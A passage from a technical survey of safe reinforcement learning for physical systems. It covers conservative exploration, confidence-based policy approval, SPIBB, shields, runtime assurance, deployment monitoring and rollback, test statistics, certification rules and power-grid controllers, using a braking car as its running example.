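A plant's state carries over from one decision to the next, which bandit models don't include. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that, because of this, running the baseline policy may not restore the budget right away. If the learner has driven the car into a traffic jam, the car is still stuck after the switch to the baseline policy. The problem is smaller when every episode starts afresh.

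The floor also has to apply to expected returns, because even the best possible policy can fall below a floor on actual returns by chance. A car could therefore meet the rule and still earn less than 95% of what the baseline policy would have earned.

Garcelon and colleagues choose each new policy using an optimistic model of the plant, then use a pessimistic model to check that the policy meets the performance floor. In a simulated stock-ordering problem, the baseline policy earned about 94% of the best possible average reward. Their algorithm always met the floor, while the same algorithm without the check often fell below it during the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps.

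The proof for continuing tasks assumes that every policy, however bad, eventually gets from any state to any other, which is false if the car can be wrecked. A guaranteed minimum return doesn't rule out crashes, so the action filter has to stay on.

A cumulative floor also allows one terrible episode if the learner has done well enough in earlier ones. *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) prevents this by applying the limit to each episode separately, as does *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023). With a floor of 95 per drive, the car could never risk a return of 0, even after many good drives. It might have to follow the baseline policy for most of a drive and experiment only where it could lose at most 5 points.

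The calculation so far assumes that the operator knows the baseline policy's average return. Suppose it could be anywhere from 96 to 104. A cautious designer might count each of the 40 baseline drives as 96 and set the floor at 95% of 104, or 98.8. The budget then shrinks with every baseline drive, so the learner never explores. Garcelon and colleagues call a method of this kind very pessimistic. The pessimism is unnecessary here because the total return from the baseline drives and the floor are both multiples of the same unknown average. Forty baseline drives return 40 times that average, and 95% of 42 drives is 39.9 times it, so the learner can make two exploratory drives whatever the average is.

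### Testing a policy before it takes over

An operator can also require evidence that a new policy performs well enough before it controls the plant. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lets the user set a minimum performance and the highest acceptable probability δ of accepting a policy that falls below it, for example 95 points and 5%.

1. Put a fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
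2. Use the training set to choose one candidate policy.
3. Use the test set to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's expected return.
4. Approve the candidate if the bound reaches the floor. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found" and keep the current policy.

The records come from a different policy, so the third step reweights them, which is called *importance sampling*. Suppose the baseline policy brakes early in 80% of drives, with an average return of 97.5, and late in 20%, with an average return of 110. A candidate policy would brake early in 40% of drives and late in 60%. Each recorded drive with late braking then gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each drive with early braking gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The weighted average is 105, which is the average return the candidate would get.

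The weights multiply over a sequence of decisions. If the candidate is only 1.05 times as likely as the baseline policy to take each recorded action, a drive of 140 steps gets a weight of more than 900. A few drives can then dominate the estimate, and the confidence bound becomes very loose. If the baseline policy never brakes late, the records contain no examples of late braking to reweight.

On Mountain Car, a standard task where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, Thomas and colleagues could never approve a change from 50 recorded episodes using the strictest bound, but they could with 900. Using a bound based on resampling the data, they could approve improvements from as few as 50 episodes, but this bound relies on an approximation, so errors can exceed the chosen rate. In the tests, fewer than 0.6% of approvals were wrong, well below the permitted 5%.

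Testing many candidates on the same data makes the result less reliable, because each test is another chance to approve a bad policy by luck. Repeating the whole procedure has a similar effect, even with fresh test data. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* gave 2δ as the upper limit on the chance of at least one wrong approval over any number of rounds, where δ is the chance allowed in each round. Thomas (2017) corrected this limit to kδ for k rounds in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. At 5% per round, the limit after ten rounds is 50%, so an operator who wants 5% overall has to test each of the ten candidates at 0.5%.

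### Keeping the baseline policy's choices where data are scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduces SPIBB, a method that builds caution into the new policy itself. SPIBB counts how often each action appears in the data for each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the baseline policy. All the remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough data.

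The table applies this to the car at 60 m and 20 m/s, using a threshold of 20 and invented data. The last column shows a relaxed version, in which the new policy may take a rare action less often than the baseline policy but not more often.

| Action | Baseline policy | Times in data | Estimated value | Unrestricted learner | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake gently | 66% | 330 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
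| Hold speed | 30% | 150 | 104 | 0% | 96% | 98% |
| Accelerate | 2% | 10 | 130 | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| Brake fully | 2% | 10 | 60 | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The unrestricted learner always accelerates because of ten lucky observations. SPIBB mostly holds the speed, an action supported by solid evidence. It also carries out one policy's action at a time, so it avoids averaging a left turn and a right turn.

Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each of several small problems and looked at the worst 1% of the resulting policies. In a grid of 25 squares, an unrestricted learner sometimes produced catastrophic policies even from large datasets, because the baseline policy took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data. The relaxed version did better than the baseline policy even in its worst 1%, although no proof guarantees that it will. In a simulated helicopter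 task with neural networks, SPIBB outperformed the baseline policy on average, while an unrestricted learner did worse.

The original version has a proof, but its guarantee is far too loose to use. For the grid, with a threshold of 20 and 95% confidence, the formula allows the new policy to be more than 120 points worse than the baseline policy, even though no policy can earn more than 1 point. Reducing the permitted loss to 0.1 would require a threshold in the millions. Researchers therefore usually set the threshold by hand, as Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) note in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*. The evidence for SPIBB at practical thresholds comes from experiments.

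Engelen and colleagues reduce the need for data by pooling observations that share a cause. If the chance of a wheel slipping is the same in 20 states and each has five observations, the pooled count is 100, which is above a threshold of 20. They report that pooling, together with discarding actions that cannot be optimal, reduces the data needed by several orders of magnitude. But the designer has to know which probabilities are the same. If the wheels slip more at high speed, pooling makes the estimates look more certain than they are.

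SPIBB also copies the baseline policy's rare mistakes, such as tailgating in 2% of cases. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) addresses this by computing a shield from the same records. The method puts an interval around the probability of every transition and assumes the worst case within it. For one transition and an error rate of 0.1%, the margin is 44 percentage points after 20 observations and 4.4 points after 2,000. The shield removes actions whose worst-case chance of reaching the goal without passing through an unsafe state is too low.

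In most tests on four problems, the shield improved both average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce. The method requires a list of unsafe states and knowledge of which transitions are possible. It also assesses only the risk from each state onward, so the total risk over an episode, including risk already taken, can exceed the threshold.

Some methods compare each new policy with the previous one instead of a fixed baseline policy. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) keep each update close to the current policy and prove that performance then never falls. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* proves that each update raises return and lowers risk, but the proof assumes exact gradients of both, and a real learner has only estimates. If each of 100 updates lowers performance by 0.1 points, the final policy is 10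 points worse, but no single comparison between successive policies will reveal the loss. Occasionally comparing the current policy with the original baseline would reveal it.

### Detecting a fall after deployment

Approval is based on old data, and Thomas and colleagues stress that their guarantee assumes conditions stay the same. The operator therefore has to keep monitoring the returns.

An alarm has to use recent drives only, because the cumulative floor responds too slowly to a drop in performance. If the learner has averaged 104 over 1,000 drives, its total score is 9,000 points above a floor of 95 per drive. If its average then drops to 90, that margin shrinks by 5 points per drive, and the learner takes 1,800 drives to reach the floor.

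The number of drives it needs depends on the size of the fall, Δ, and the standard deviation, σ:

n = ((z_α + z_β) · σ/Δ)²

Here z_α is 1.645 for a 5% chance of a false alarm, and z_β is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. With a fall of 5 points and a standard deviation of 20, n is about 99. The alarm goes off if the average over 99 drives is below 96.7. Detecting a fall of 2.5 points takes about 396 drives.

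Using more of the information in each episode can reveal a fall in performance sooner. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2020) developed a test for such falls that accounts for rewards within an episode depending on one another and following different distributions at different times. On simulated control problems with altered conditions, it was often orders of magnitude more powerful than standard tests.

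Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. An operator who runs a 5% test on each new batch of 99 drives has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 batches. Lowering the rate to 0.25% per check keeps that chance below 5%, but each check then needs about 213 drives rather than 99. Greenberg and Mannor instead set the alarm threshold by resampling recorded episodes, which limits the false-alarm rate while the test runs continuously.

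### When the baseline policy's performance changes too

In winter, both the learner and the baseline policy may receive less reward. If the alarm compares the learner's reward with a fixed average of 100 from last summer, it will go off, but returning to the baseline policy won't help. The baseline policy alone can also get worse, for example if engineers tuned it for tyres the car no longer uses.

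An operator can compare the learner fairly with the baseline policy by continuing to run the baseline in a random share of drives over the same period. If the operator uses the baseline only in bad weather, the learner will look better than it is.

| Learner now | Baseline policy now | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 100 | The learner has become worse | Return to the baseline policy |
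| 92 | 92 | Conditions or the car have changed | Keep the learner and look for the cause |
| 93 | 88 | The baseline policy is out of date | Keep the learner, retune the baseline policy and certify it again |
| 100 | 106 | Conditions have improved, but the learner has not benefited | Return to the baseline policy and retrain |

A fixed comparison with 100 would get the last three cases wrong. But a live comparison takes longer because both averages are uncertain. If the baseline policy gets half the drives, detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 396 drives in total. If it gets only a tenth, it takes about 1,100. Comparing drives on the same route in similar weather reduces that number, to 275 if it halves the standard deviation.

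The third case is more urgent if the baseline policy is also the emergency fallback, because its certified region may no longer be valid.

### Rolling back and restoring the learner

Operators should settle the rollback procedure before deployment, while nobody is under pressure to keep a favourite policy running.

1. *Record every episode.* The log needs the versions of the learner, the baseline policy and the action filter, and whether random assignment chose the policy. It also needs the return, costs, filter interventions and conditions such as weather or load. For each action, it should include the probability with which the policy chose it, because importance sampling can't work without this number.
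2. *Let the alarm trigger the rollback automatically.* A needless rollback costs a few points per drive, so it does not require a meeting. Since nothing is in immediate danger, the switch can wait until the end of the episode, which avoids a jolt.
3. *Freeze the learner.* If it keeps updating, engineers can no longer examine the policy that caused the fall.
4. *Find the cause.* Engineers compare both policies over the same period and check the sensors, the reward calculation and recent software changes.
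5. *Restore the learner in stages.* It might get 5% of drives at first, with a floor on the total return.

The system should not be able to restore the learner by itself. The person responsible for the plant makes that decision, and the team that trained the learner should supply the evidence but not approve it. The evidence should explain why performance fell and show that the new version passed an approval test on data not used to choose it. Each attempt counts as another round of testing, so a team that submits ten versions must meet a stricter error rate than a team that submits one.

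A few good drives are not enough to show that the restored learner meets the 95-point floor. If it averages 100 over 20 drives, its true average could still be as low as 92.6 at 95% confidence. After 99 drives with the same average, the lower bound is 96.7, which is above the floor. If the learner gets 5% of drives, collecting those 99 takes almost 2,000 drives in total. The operator can speed this up by raising the learner's share in steps, as long as the spare budget covers the worst case at each step.

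Thomas and colleagues keep a list of every policy that has passed the test, starting with the original one, and run the one with the highest predicted return. After a rollback, an earlier version of the learner may therefore be a better choice than the baseline policy, if its test result still holds under current conditions.

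## Working out what has been guaranteed and what tests can show

The proofs behind these methods bound different quantities, apply at different times and depend on different assumptions about the plant. "Provably safe" can describe both a filter that prevents every collision as long as the brakes can decelerate the vehicle at 5 m/s² and a training method that lowers the average penalty for unsafe behaviour.

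The table sorts the main kinds of guarantee. It includes one new method, LSVI-NEW, which Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) developed in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*.

| What the proof limits | Method | Does it cover training? | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of the finished policy | SB-TRPO, idealised version | No | Finite states and actions; exact return and cost of every policy |
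| Change in expected cost at each small update | SB-TRPO, practical version | Only the direction of change, so violations can continue | Exact gradients |
| Expected cost of every episode, with high probability | ActSafe | Yes | Bounded model error; a known safe start |
| Every step of every episode, with high probability | LSVI-NEW | Yes | A known safe start; a known list of possible next states; full observation |
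| Every step, without exception | Shield | Yes, and later operation | A finite-state model that includes every outcome; a start in the safe set; full observation |
| Every step, without exception | CBF or predictive filter | Yes, and later operation | A correct model or bounded error; a start in the safe set; full observation |
| Every step, as long as the baseline policy can recover | Simplex architecture | Yes, and later operation | A verified monitor and baseline policy; known delays; reliable measurements |

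Some of these assumptions are much easier to meet than others. Engineers can measure how hard a car brakes and repeat the measurement as the brakes wear, and a baseline policy provides the known safe start. But no real learner has exact gradients, so a proof that needs them can explain why a method tends to work but does not cover an actual training run. Full observation is easy to overlook because papers rarely list it, but the definition of a policy assumes that the controller can measure the state.

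### Bounds on lost reward

*Regret* is the total return a learner gives up compared with the best safe policy. If the best safe policy has an average return of 100 per drive, and the policies the learner uses on its first three drives average 90, 95 and 98, its regret after three drives is 17. A useful bound on regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

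With LSVI-NEW, Shi and colleagues combine such a bound with a hard limit at every step. After each step, the learner receives a noisy reading of a safety value between 0 and 1. The value itself must never exceed a fixed limit. For the car, it could rise as the distance left shrinks towards the stopping distance.

1. It collects data for a set number of episodes while staying within a policy known to be safe.
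2. It estimates the safety value of every possible transition and adds a margin for uncertainty.
3. It works backwards from the last step of the episode. An action remains available only if the estimate plus margin is within the limit for every possible next state, and each of those states also has an available action.
4. Among the available actions, it takes the one with the highest estimated return plus a bonus for uncertainty about safety, both at the current step and at other steps of the episode.

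The third step resembles the calculation for a shield, but uses estimates from data instead of a finished model. At 45 m and 20 m/s, the learner rules out holding the speed because it leads to 35 m, where no action is available. The bonuses counteract this caution. Without them, the learner might never use a good action early in the drive, because it would never collect the data needed to show that the later states are safe.

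Shi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − p, the algorithm stays within the limit at every step of every episode. The designer chooses p, and if it is set to 1%, the chance of even one violation during the whole training run is at most 1%.

For N episodes of H steps each, the regret is at most of the order of

m^1.5 · H³ · √N / Δ

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here m is the number of features that describe a transition, and Δ is the gap between the limit and the safety value of the starting policy, less an allowance for how much the outcome of one action can vary. Four times as many episodes double the total regret and halve the average loss per episode.

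Shi and colleagues also prove that, in the hardest cases, any safe algorithm that trains for long enough has a regret of at least H/(24Δ²). With 140 steps and Δ at 0.1, this minimum is about 580 points, and halving Δ quadruples it. So a starting policy that keeps well away from the limit reduces the regret of safe learning, even if its own return is low.

The upper bound shows how the loss grows, but it is far too large to predict the loss on a real car. No step can earn more than 1 point in this setting, so regret cannot exceed 140 points per drive. Even with just two features and Δ at 0.1, the bound falls below that maximum only after about 300 billion drives, which would take almost 700,000 years at 70 seconds each. The algorithm may learn much faster in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee that.

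The safety proof also depends on strong assumptions. The learner must know in advance which states can follow each action, though not how likely they are. Shi and colleagues explain that this is unavoidable because a learner with a wrong list of possible next states may reject the best action forever if the list includes an unsafe state that never occurs, or may enter an unsafe state that the list omits.

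The regret bound also requires that the learner can move gradually from the known safe action to the best one without passing through an unsafe action. This is realistic for braking, but not for switching from one side of the obstacle to the other.

### Bounds on violations

If no safe policy is known at the start, the learner cannot rule out violations in its first episode, so researchers try to bound the total violation instead. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) does this, assuming only that some safe policy exists from the starting state.

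The total excess depends on whether good episodes can cancel bad ones. Suppose the car is allowed seven steps with a short time gap per drive. If one policy has an expected 14 such steps and the next has none, the average is 7 and the net excess is zero, but counting only the steps over the limit gives a total of 7. The step-wise paper counts only the excess, at every step.

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) also does not let safe episodes cancel out violations in others. With high probability, and after enough episodes, its algorithm keeps the total violation almost constant however long training continues. In exchange, its regret bound over N episodes grows with N^(5/6). Halving the bound on average loss per episode takes 64 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many for a regret bound that grows with √N.

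In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), violations occur only in a first phase, while the learner estimates how the plant behaves. With a chosen probability, every later policy stays within the limit. But the bound on the length of the first phase grows with the fourth power of the episode length, so doubling the length of a drive can multiply the bound by 16.

These three papers all measure expected cost, so even a total violation of zero permits individual violations unless the limit itself is zero.

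### How small risks add up

Suppose an action filter has at most a one-in-a-million chance of approving an unsafe action at each decision. The car makes two decisions per second, or 7,200 per hour. The chance of at least one error in an hour cannot exceed the sum of the chances for each decision, which is at most 0.72%. The calculation continues in the table.

| Driving time | Decisions | Upper limit from the sum | Chance if errors are independent |
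|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7,200 | 0.72% | 0.72% |
| 10 hours | 72,000 | 7.2% | 6.9% |
| 100 hours | 720,000 | 72% | 51% |
| 1,000 hours | 7.2 million | none (above 100%) | 99.9% |

The sum is valid however the errors depend on one another. If errors cluster, as when one faulty sensor causes hundreds in a row, the chance of at least one error is lower than the sum. An operator who wants to keep that chance below 1% over 1,000 hours, without assuming that errors cluster, needs an error rate of about 1.4 per billion decisions. A fleet of 1,000 cars drives 1,000 hours in one hour.

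### A limit that does not depend on the learner

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft from September 2026, calculate the risk for a system that checks every action from an unverified controller and switches to a verified baseline policy if the action fails. Over a whole run,

chance of any violation ≤ Γ + Σεₜ + η

- Γ is the chance that the true state is ever outside the range that the controller estimates from its sensors.
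- εₜ is the chance that the check at step t approves an action that is not safe for every state in that range.
- η is the remaining chance that the safety argument from the design stage is wrong, for example because the baseline policy fails to recover.

Suppose Γ is 0.1% for an hour of driving, η is 0.05% and each εₜ is one in a million. The total is then 0.87%, including 0.72 percentage points from the check. If the check is an exact calculation with no random element, like the car's stopping condition, every εₜ is zero and the total falls to 0.15%. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend confining all statistical risk to the estimate of the state. Γ also covers the whole hour, so it doesn't grow with each decision.

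The range has to cover all measurements together. If the distance and the speed are each within their ranges 95% of the time and their errors are independent, both are within their ranges only 90% of the time. With 13 such measurements, all of them are within their ranges only 51% of the time.

A wider range makes the car more cautious. Suppose the car is 52 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, but its measurements only narrow the distance to between 50 and 54 m and the speed to between 19.5 and 20.5 m/s. With exact measurements, it could accelerate at 0.93 m/s². To be safe in the worst case, at 50 m and 20.5 m/s, it has to brake at 1.06 m/s².

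The sum doesn't depend on the learner, so the limit stays the same after retraining, or even if someone replaces the learner with a malicious program halfway through the drive. A bad learner only makes the baseline policy take over more often. The Simplex architecture was attractive for learning controllers because it promised this independence, which the sum expresses mathematically. The guarantee holds only if the learner has no other way to control the plant. A shortcut that skips the check whenever the learner reports high confidence would invalidate the guarantee, because a bad learner can report high confidence every time. The check also has to be reliable for all approved actions together, because a test that wrongly passes 5% of unsafe actions has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten if its errors are independent.

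The draft contains proofs but no experiments, and it does not explain how engineers find the safe actions. It covers a single check between learner and plant, so a car with separate checks for steering and braking would need a new calculation.

### States that the sensors cannot tell apart

Suppose the car is 55 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. If it holds that speed for another step before braking, it needs 50 m to stop on a dry road but 60 m on a wet one, where the brakes reach only 4 m/s². Holding the speed is therefore safe only on the dry road. If the sensors give the same readings on both roads, a filter that approves this action on 99% of dry approaches also approves it on 99% of wet ones.

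Wan and colleagues prove a general version:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the chance of approving an unsafe action in the dangerous state, and β is the chance of withholding that action in the state where it is safe. δ measures how well the sensors distinguish the two states. It is 0 if every reading is equally likely in both states and 1 if no reading can occur in both. The chance of approval can differ between the two states by at most δ, because the filter relies only on the sensor readings. If δ is 0, any algorithm that rarely approves the action when it is unsafe must also usually withhold it when it is safe.

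Suppose a camera classifies the road as wet on 70% of wet roads and on 10% of dry ones, which gives a δ of 0.6. A filter that follows the camera's classification approves the action on 30% of wet approaches and withholds it on 10% of dry ones. These error rates add up to 0.4, the smallest total possible. The trade-off is much worse if the filter may approve the action on at most 1% of wet approaches, because it then has to withhold it on about 97% of dry ones.

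More measurements help only if the two states affect the readings differently. Suppose the noise is normally distributed and the wet road shifts each reading by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. Then δ is at most 0.1 after four readings and at most 0.5 after a hundred. If the road has no effect on the readings, δ stays at 0 however many are taken. Gentle braking earlier in the drive is more informative because its effect depends on the road.

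Despite this result, it may still be possible to control such plants safely. The designer can keep the car off wet roads, or the filter can approve only actions that are safe on both kinds of road, which here means braking. If no such action exists, the baseline policy has to take over. But a filter cannot determine which kind of road the car is on from readings that don't depend on the road.

### What clean tests show

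Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each independent test. The chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible after n clean tests:

p ≈ 3/n

After 500 clean episodes, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, or six collisions in a thousand approaches for the car. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean episodes, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. If one of the 500 episodes fails, the upper limit rises to about 0.95%.

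This rule applies only to the conditions the tests represent. Suppose 2% of a car's drives are on ice, where the policy fails in 30% of cases. Its overall failure rate is 0.6%, yet it could complete 500 tests on dry roads without a failure. Testers often deliberately choose difficult cases, such as an obstacle just behind a bend. This helps them find weaknesses, but the share of failures in such tests is not the failure rate in normal use. A series of simulator tests without a failure limits only the failure rate in that simulator.

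The rule also doesn't hold for training episodes, because they are not independent. Each policy results from what happened in earlier episodes, so a lucky start can shape the whole run. The episodes also share initial network weights, a plant and often the weather. And since the policy keeps changing, the series has no single failure rate. Early episodes tested policies that have since been replaced, and even the latest ones don't show how the policy will behave after its next update.

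The five training runs of 100 clean episodes each that RL-AR achieved on each task therefore provide less evidence than 500 independent tests. As a rough guide, m related episodes per run with a correlation of r count as m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 500 episodes count as about 46, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.6% to about 6%. For the share of whole training runs that contain a failure, the sample is only five runs, and the true share could be as high as 45%.

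To test the finished policy, engineers should freeze it and run it from new, randomly chosen starting conditions. To test safety during training, they have to repeat the training. They need 299 training runs without a violation to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such runs contain one, which is feasible in a fast simulator but rarely on a real plant.

Proof and testing can complement each other here. Tests could not establish an error rate of 1.4 per billion decisions in a reasonable time, but an exact stopping calculation has no random errors. Engineers can then use tests to check the calculation's assumptions, such as braking strength and sensor delay.

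### What a test report should include

A single score for the finished policy leaves out most of what an operator needs. A report should state at least the following.

- *Violations during training.* The report should give the total for each run and show when the violations occurred. An average over runs can hide one run with all of them.
- *Safety probability.* This needs the number of independent episodes and a confidence interval. An average cost is not enough, since a Safety Gymnasium policy can meet the usual budget and still commit violations in a third of its episodes.
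- *Severity.* A collision at 20 m/s has 400 times the energy of one at 1 m/s, but both add 1 to a simple count. For the car, the report could list impact speeds, and for a patient, how low the glucose fell and for how long.
- *Intervention rate.* If the filter or the baseline policy corrects half of the learner's actions, the clean record belongs largely to them.
- *Behaviour under model error.* The report should show results for several sizes of error, including ones large enough to cause failures.

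The last item can be a short series of impact speeds for increasingly weak brakes. If the filter assumes a deceleration of 5 m/s² and starts full braking 40 m from the obstacle, brakes that are 10% weaker lead to a collision at 6.3 m/s. The impact speed is 8.9 m/s at 20% weaker and 11 m/s at 30%. Because a 10% error produces more than half the impact speed of a 30% error, an operator should keep a margin even if the model seems accurate.

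### What certifiers ask for

The most detailed standard for this kind of system comes from aviation. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (ASTM F3269, 2021) describes run-time assurance for aircraft with functions, including machine learning, that engineers cannot certify by the usual methods. ASTM, an international standards organisation, wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft. The learner corresponds to the standard's "complex function" and the baseline policy to its "recovery function". One of its examples is the ground collision avoidance system, in which the pilot is the unverified controller.

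A central requirement is that the system operates only within its *coverage*, the conditions in which engineers have shown both that the monitor detects dangerous behaviour and that the baseline policy can recover from it. The designer has to ensure this because nothing limits the system's behaviour outside its coverage. If a car's monitor works up to 25 m/s in daylight, and its baseline policy works up to 20 m/s by day and night, the coverage is up to 20 m/s in daylight.

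The designer also has to

- measure every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery
- prevent harmful jolts when control changes hands
- check the consistency of incoming data
- detect and handle failures of the monitor, the switch and the baseline policy.

The standard recommends but does not require keeping the false alarm rate acceptable and preventing frequent switching. It also advises against using run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed controller. A separate safety assessment of the aircraft determines how rigorously engineers have to develop the monitor and the baseline policy.

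The 2021 edition, which ASTM lists as active, allows manufacturers to upgrade the unverified function after certification with as few changes to the approval as possible. The proof by Wan and colleagues shows that this requires a check that remains valid for any learner and that no learner can bypass. Following the standard is not the same as certification, though. When ASTM wrote it, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such functions.

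Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust against errors and faults, and names backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. A verified baseline policy fits that description. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties in July 2026, so they do not apply yet.

| System | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
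| AI in products under EU product safety law | 2 August 2028 |

The earlier date applies to AI in critical infrastructure and the later one to medical devices, according to the National Law Review, so a power grid controller could have to comply eight months before an insulin pump.

The same regulation narrows the definition of a safety component. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it only optimises performance. A learned action filter would probably count as a safety component, while a learner used only to save energy might not.

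The Act's full set of high-risk duties no longer applies directly to machines such as industrial robots, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an unofficial guide. Instead, the European Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For aircraft, the authorities must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write new aviation rules on AI safety components.

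Most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The manufacturer of a controller that keeps learning will have to establish whether an update counts as such a change.

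## Results on power grids and energy systems

A learning controller on a power grid has to keep every line, generator and battery within its limits at the same time. Some of these limits can be exceeded for several minutes, but others require the controller to react within a fraction of a second.

### The limits and their time scales

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) expresses the main limits as inequalities. The voltage band in the table is a typical 5% either side of the nominal value.

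| Limit | Condition |
|---|---|
| Voltage at each node | 0.95 ≤ V ≤ 1.05, as a fraction of the nominal voltage |
| Line loading | ρ = current / rated current ≤ 1 |
| Generator capability | 0 ≤ P ≤ P_max and P² + Q² ≤ S² |
| Battery | charge between a minimum and a maximum, with a cap on charging and discharging power |

P is active power, which does useful work. Q is reactive power, which flows back and forth between source and load and helps support the voltage. S is the generator's rating, so a generator rated at 1 that delivers 0.8 of active power can supply at most 0.6 of reactive power.

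Generator and battery limits are hard, but they are also easy to enforce, because the controller can cut off each request at the limit. The difficulty with a battery is that its charge carries over from one step to the next:

charge(next) = charge + (Δt/E) · (η·P_in − P_out/η)

where E is the battery's capacity, η its efficiency, and P_in and P_out the charging and discharging power. With a capacity of 2 MWh and an efficiency of 0.9, an hour at 0.5 MW uses up 28 percentage points of charge. If the charge must not fall below 20%, the battery has to be 76% full before a two-hour evening peak.

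The limit on a line is largely a limit on its temperature, which takes minutes to rise. Suppose a line may get 40 °C warmer than the air, which eventually happens at ρ = 1, and that it heats up with a time constant of 10 minutes. Two such lines run in parallel, each at 60% of its rating. If one fails, the other carries 120%. Heating grows with the square of the current, so the remaining line starts at 14.4 °C above the air and heads for 57.6 °C. It reaches 40 °C after

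t = 10 · ln((57.6 − 14.4)/(57.6 − 40)) ≈ 9 minutes

The limit on this line's current is in effect soft for nine minutes and hard afterwards. A controller that acts every five minutes has at least one chance to reduce the load in those nine minutes. The operator could also keep both lines at 50% of capacity or less, so that either can carry the whole load. Engineers call this *N-1 security*, the ability to survive the loss of any single component.

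Emergency frequency control has far less time to act, often only tens of milliseconds according to the review, because frequency starts to fall as soon as a power station fails. The review describes safe reinforcement learning as unsuitable for protective relays, which have to respond to any fault within milliseconds, because training can't cover every fault. It also advises against using it for the most critical dispatch decisions, since a learner may occasionally break a limit.

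Researchers often treat grid limits as softer than they are. The review lists 36 studies on stability control or dispatch (the sharing of demand among generators). Of these, 20 use soft limits, including three on emergency control.

### A rule-based fallback for heat and electricity

*Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to enforce a hard limit in an energy system. Ceusters and colleagues simulated a site with a gas boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power unit, wind and solar power, a battery and a heat store. Every 15 minutes, the learner chose settings to keep energy costs low. The hard limit was that heat production had to match demand to within 15%, a tolerance they acknowledge is fairly high. They assumed an electricity connection large enough for any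 load, so line loading was not a constraint.

Functions known in advance predict how much heat each setting will produce. If the learner's action fails the check, the SafeFallback method applies a simple rule instead, which runs the combined heat and power unit first and lets the boiler cover the rest. The learner then stores the executed action with its reward and the rejected action with an added penalty. A second method, GiveSafe, has no fallback policy. It penalises the learner and makes it choose again until an action passes.

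The table compares these methods with an unrestricted learner and with OptLayer, an earlier filter that moves each action to the nearest permitted one. The score combines energy cost and heat mismatch, scaled so that the trained unrestricted learner scores 100%. Each method had five training runs of 15 simulated years.

| Method | Score before training | Score after training | Heat mismatch before | Heat mismatch after |
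|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 35.5% | 100% | 146% | 21.0% |
| SafeFallback | 94.6% | 102.9% | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| GiveSafe | 82.8% | 98.2% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| OptLayer | 77.8% | 104.0% | 15.6% | 10.4% |

SafeFallback started well because the rule made most of the decisions before training. Its heat mismatch then grew as the learner used part of the tolerance to save money. The unrestricted learner never got within the tolerance, even after 15 years.

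Ceusters and colleagues say their methods guarantee the hard limit, but the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the functions that predict the heat. They fitted these functions to historical data, with average errors of 0.3% to 1.4% of each device's range. OptLayer had to use simpler linear equations and slightly exceeded the tolerance before training. A designer can allow for such errors by setting a stricter tolerance in the check than the plant requires.

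### Simulating each action before it reaches the grid

Disconnecting one line in a transmission grid redistributes power over all the others, so no simple function predicts the effect of an action. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) therefore uses a simulator to check actions. The tests run in Grid2Op, a simulator that researchers also use for grid-control competitions.

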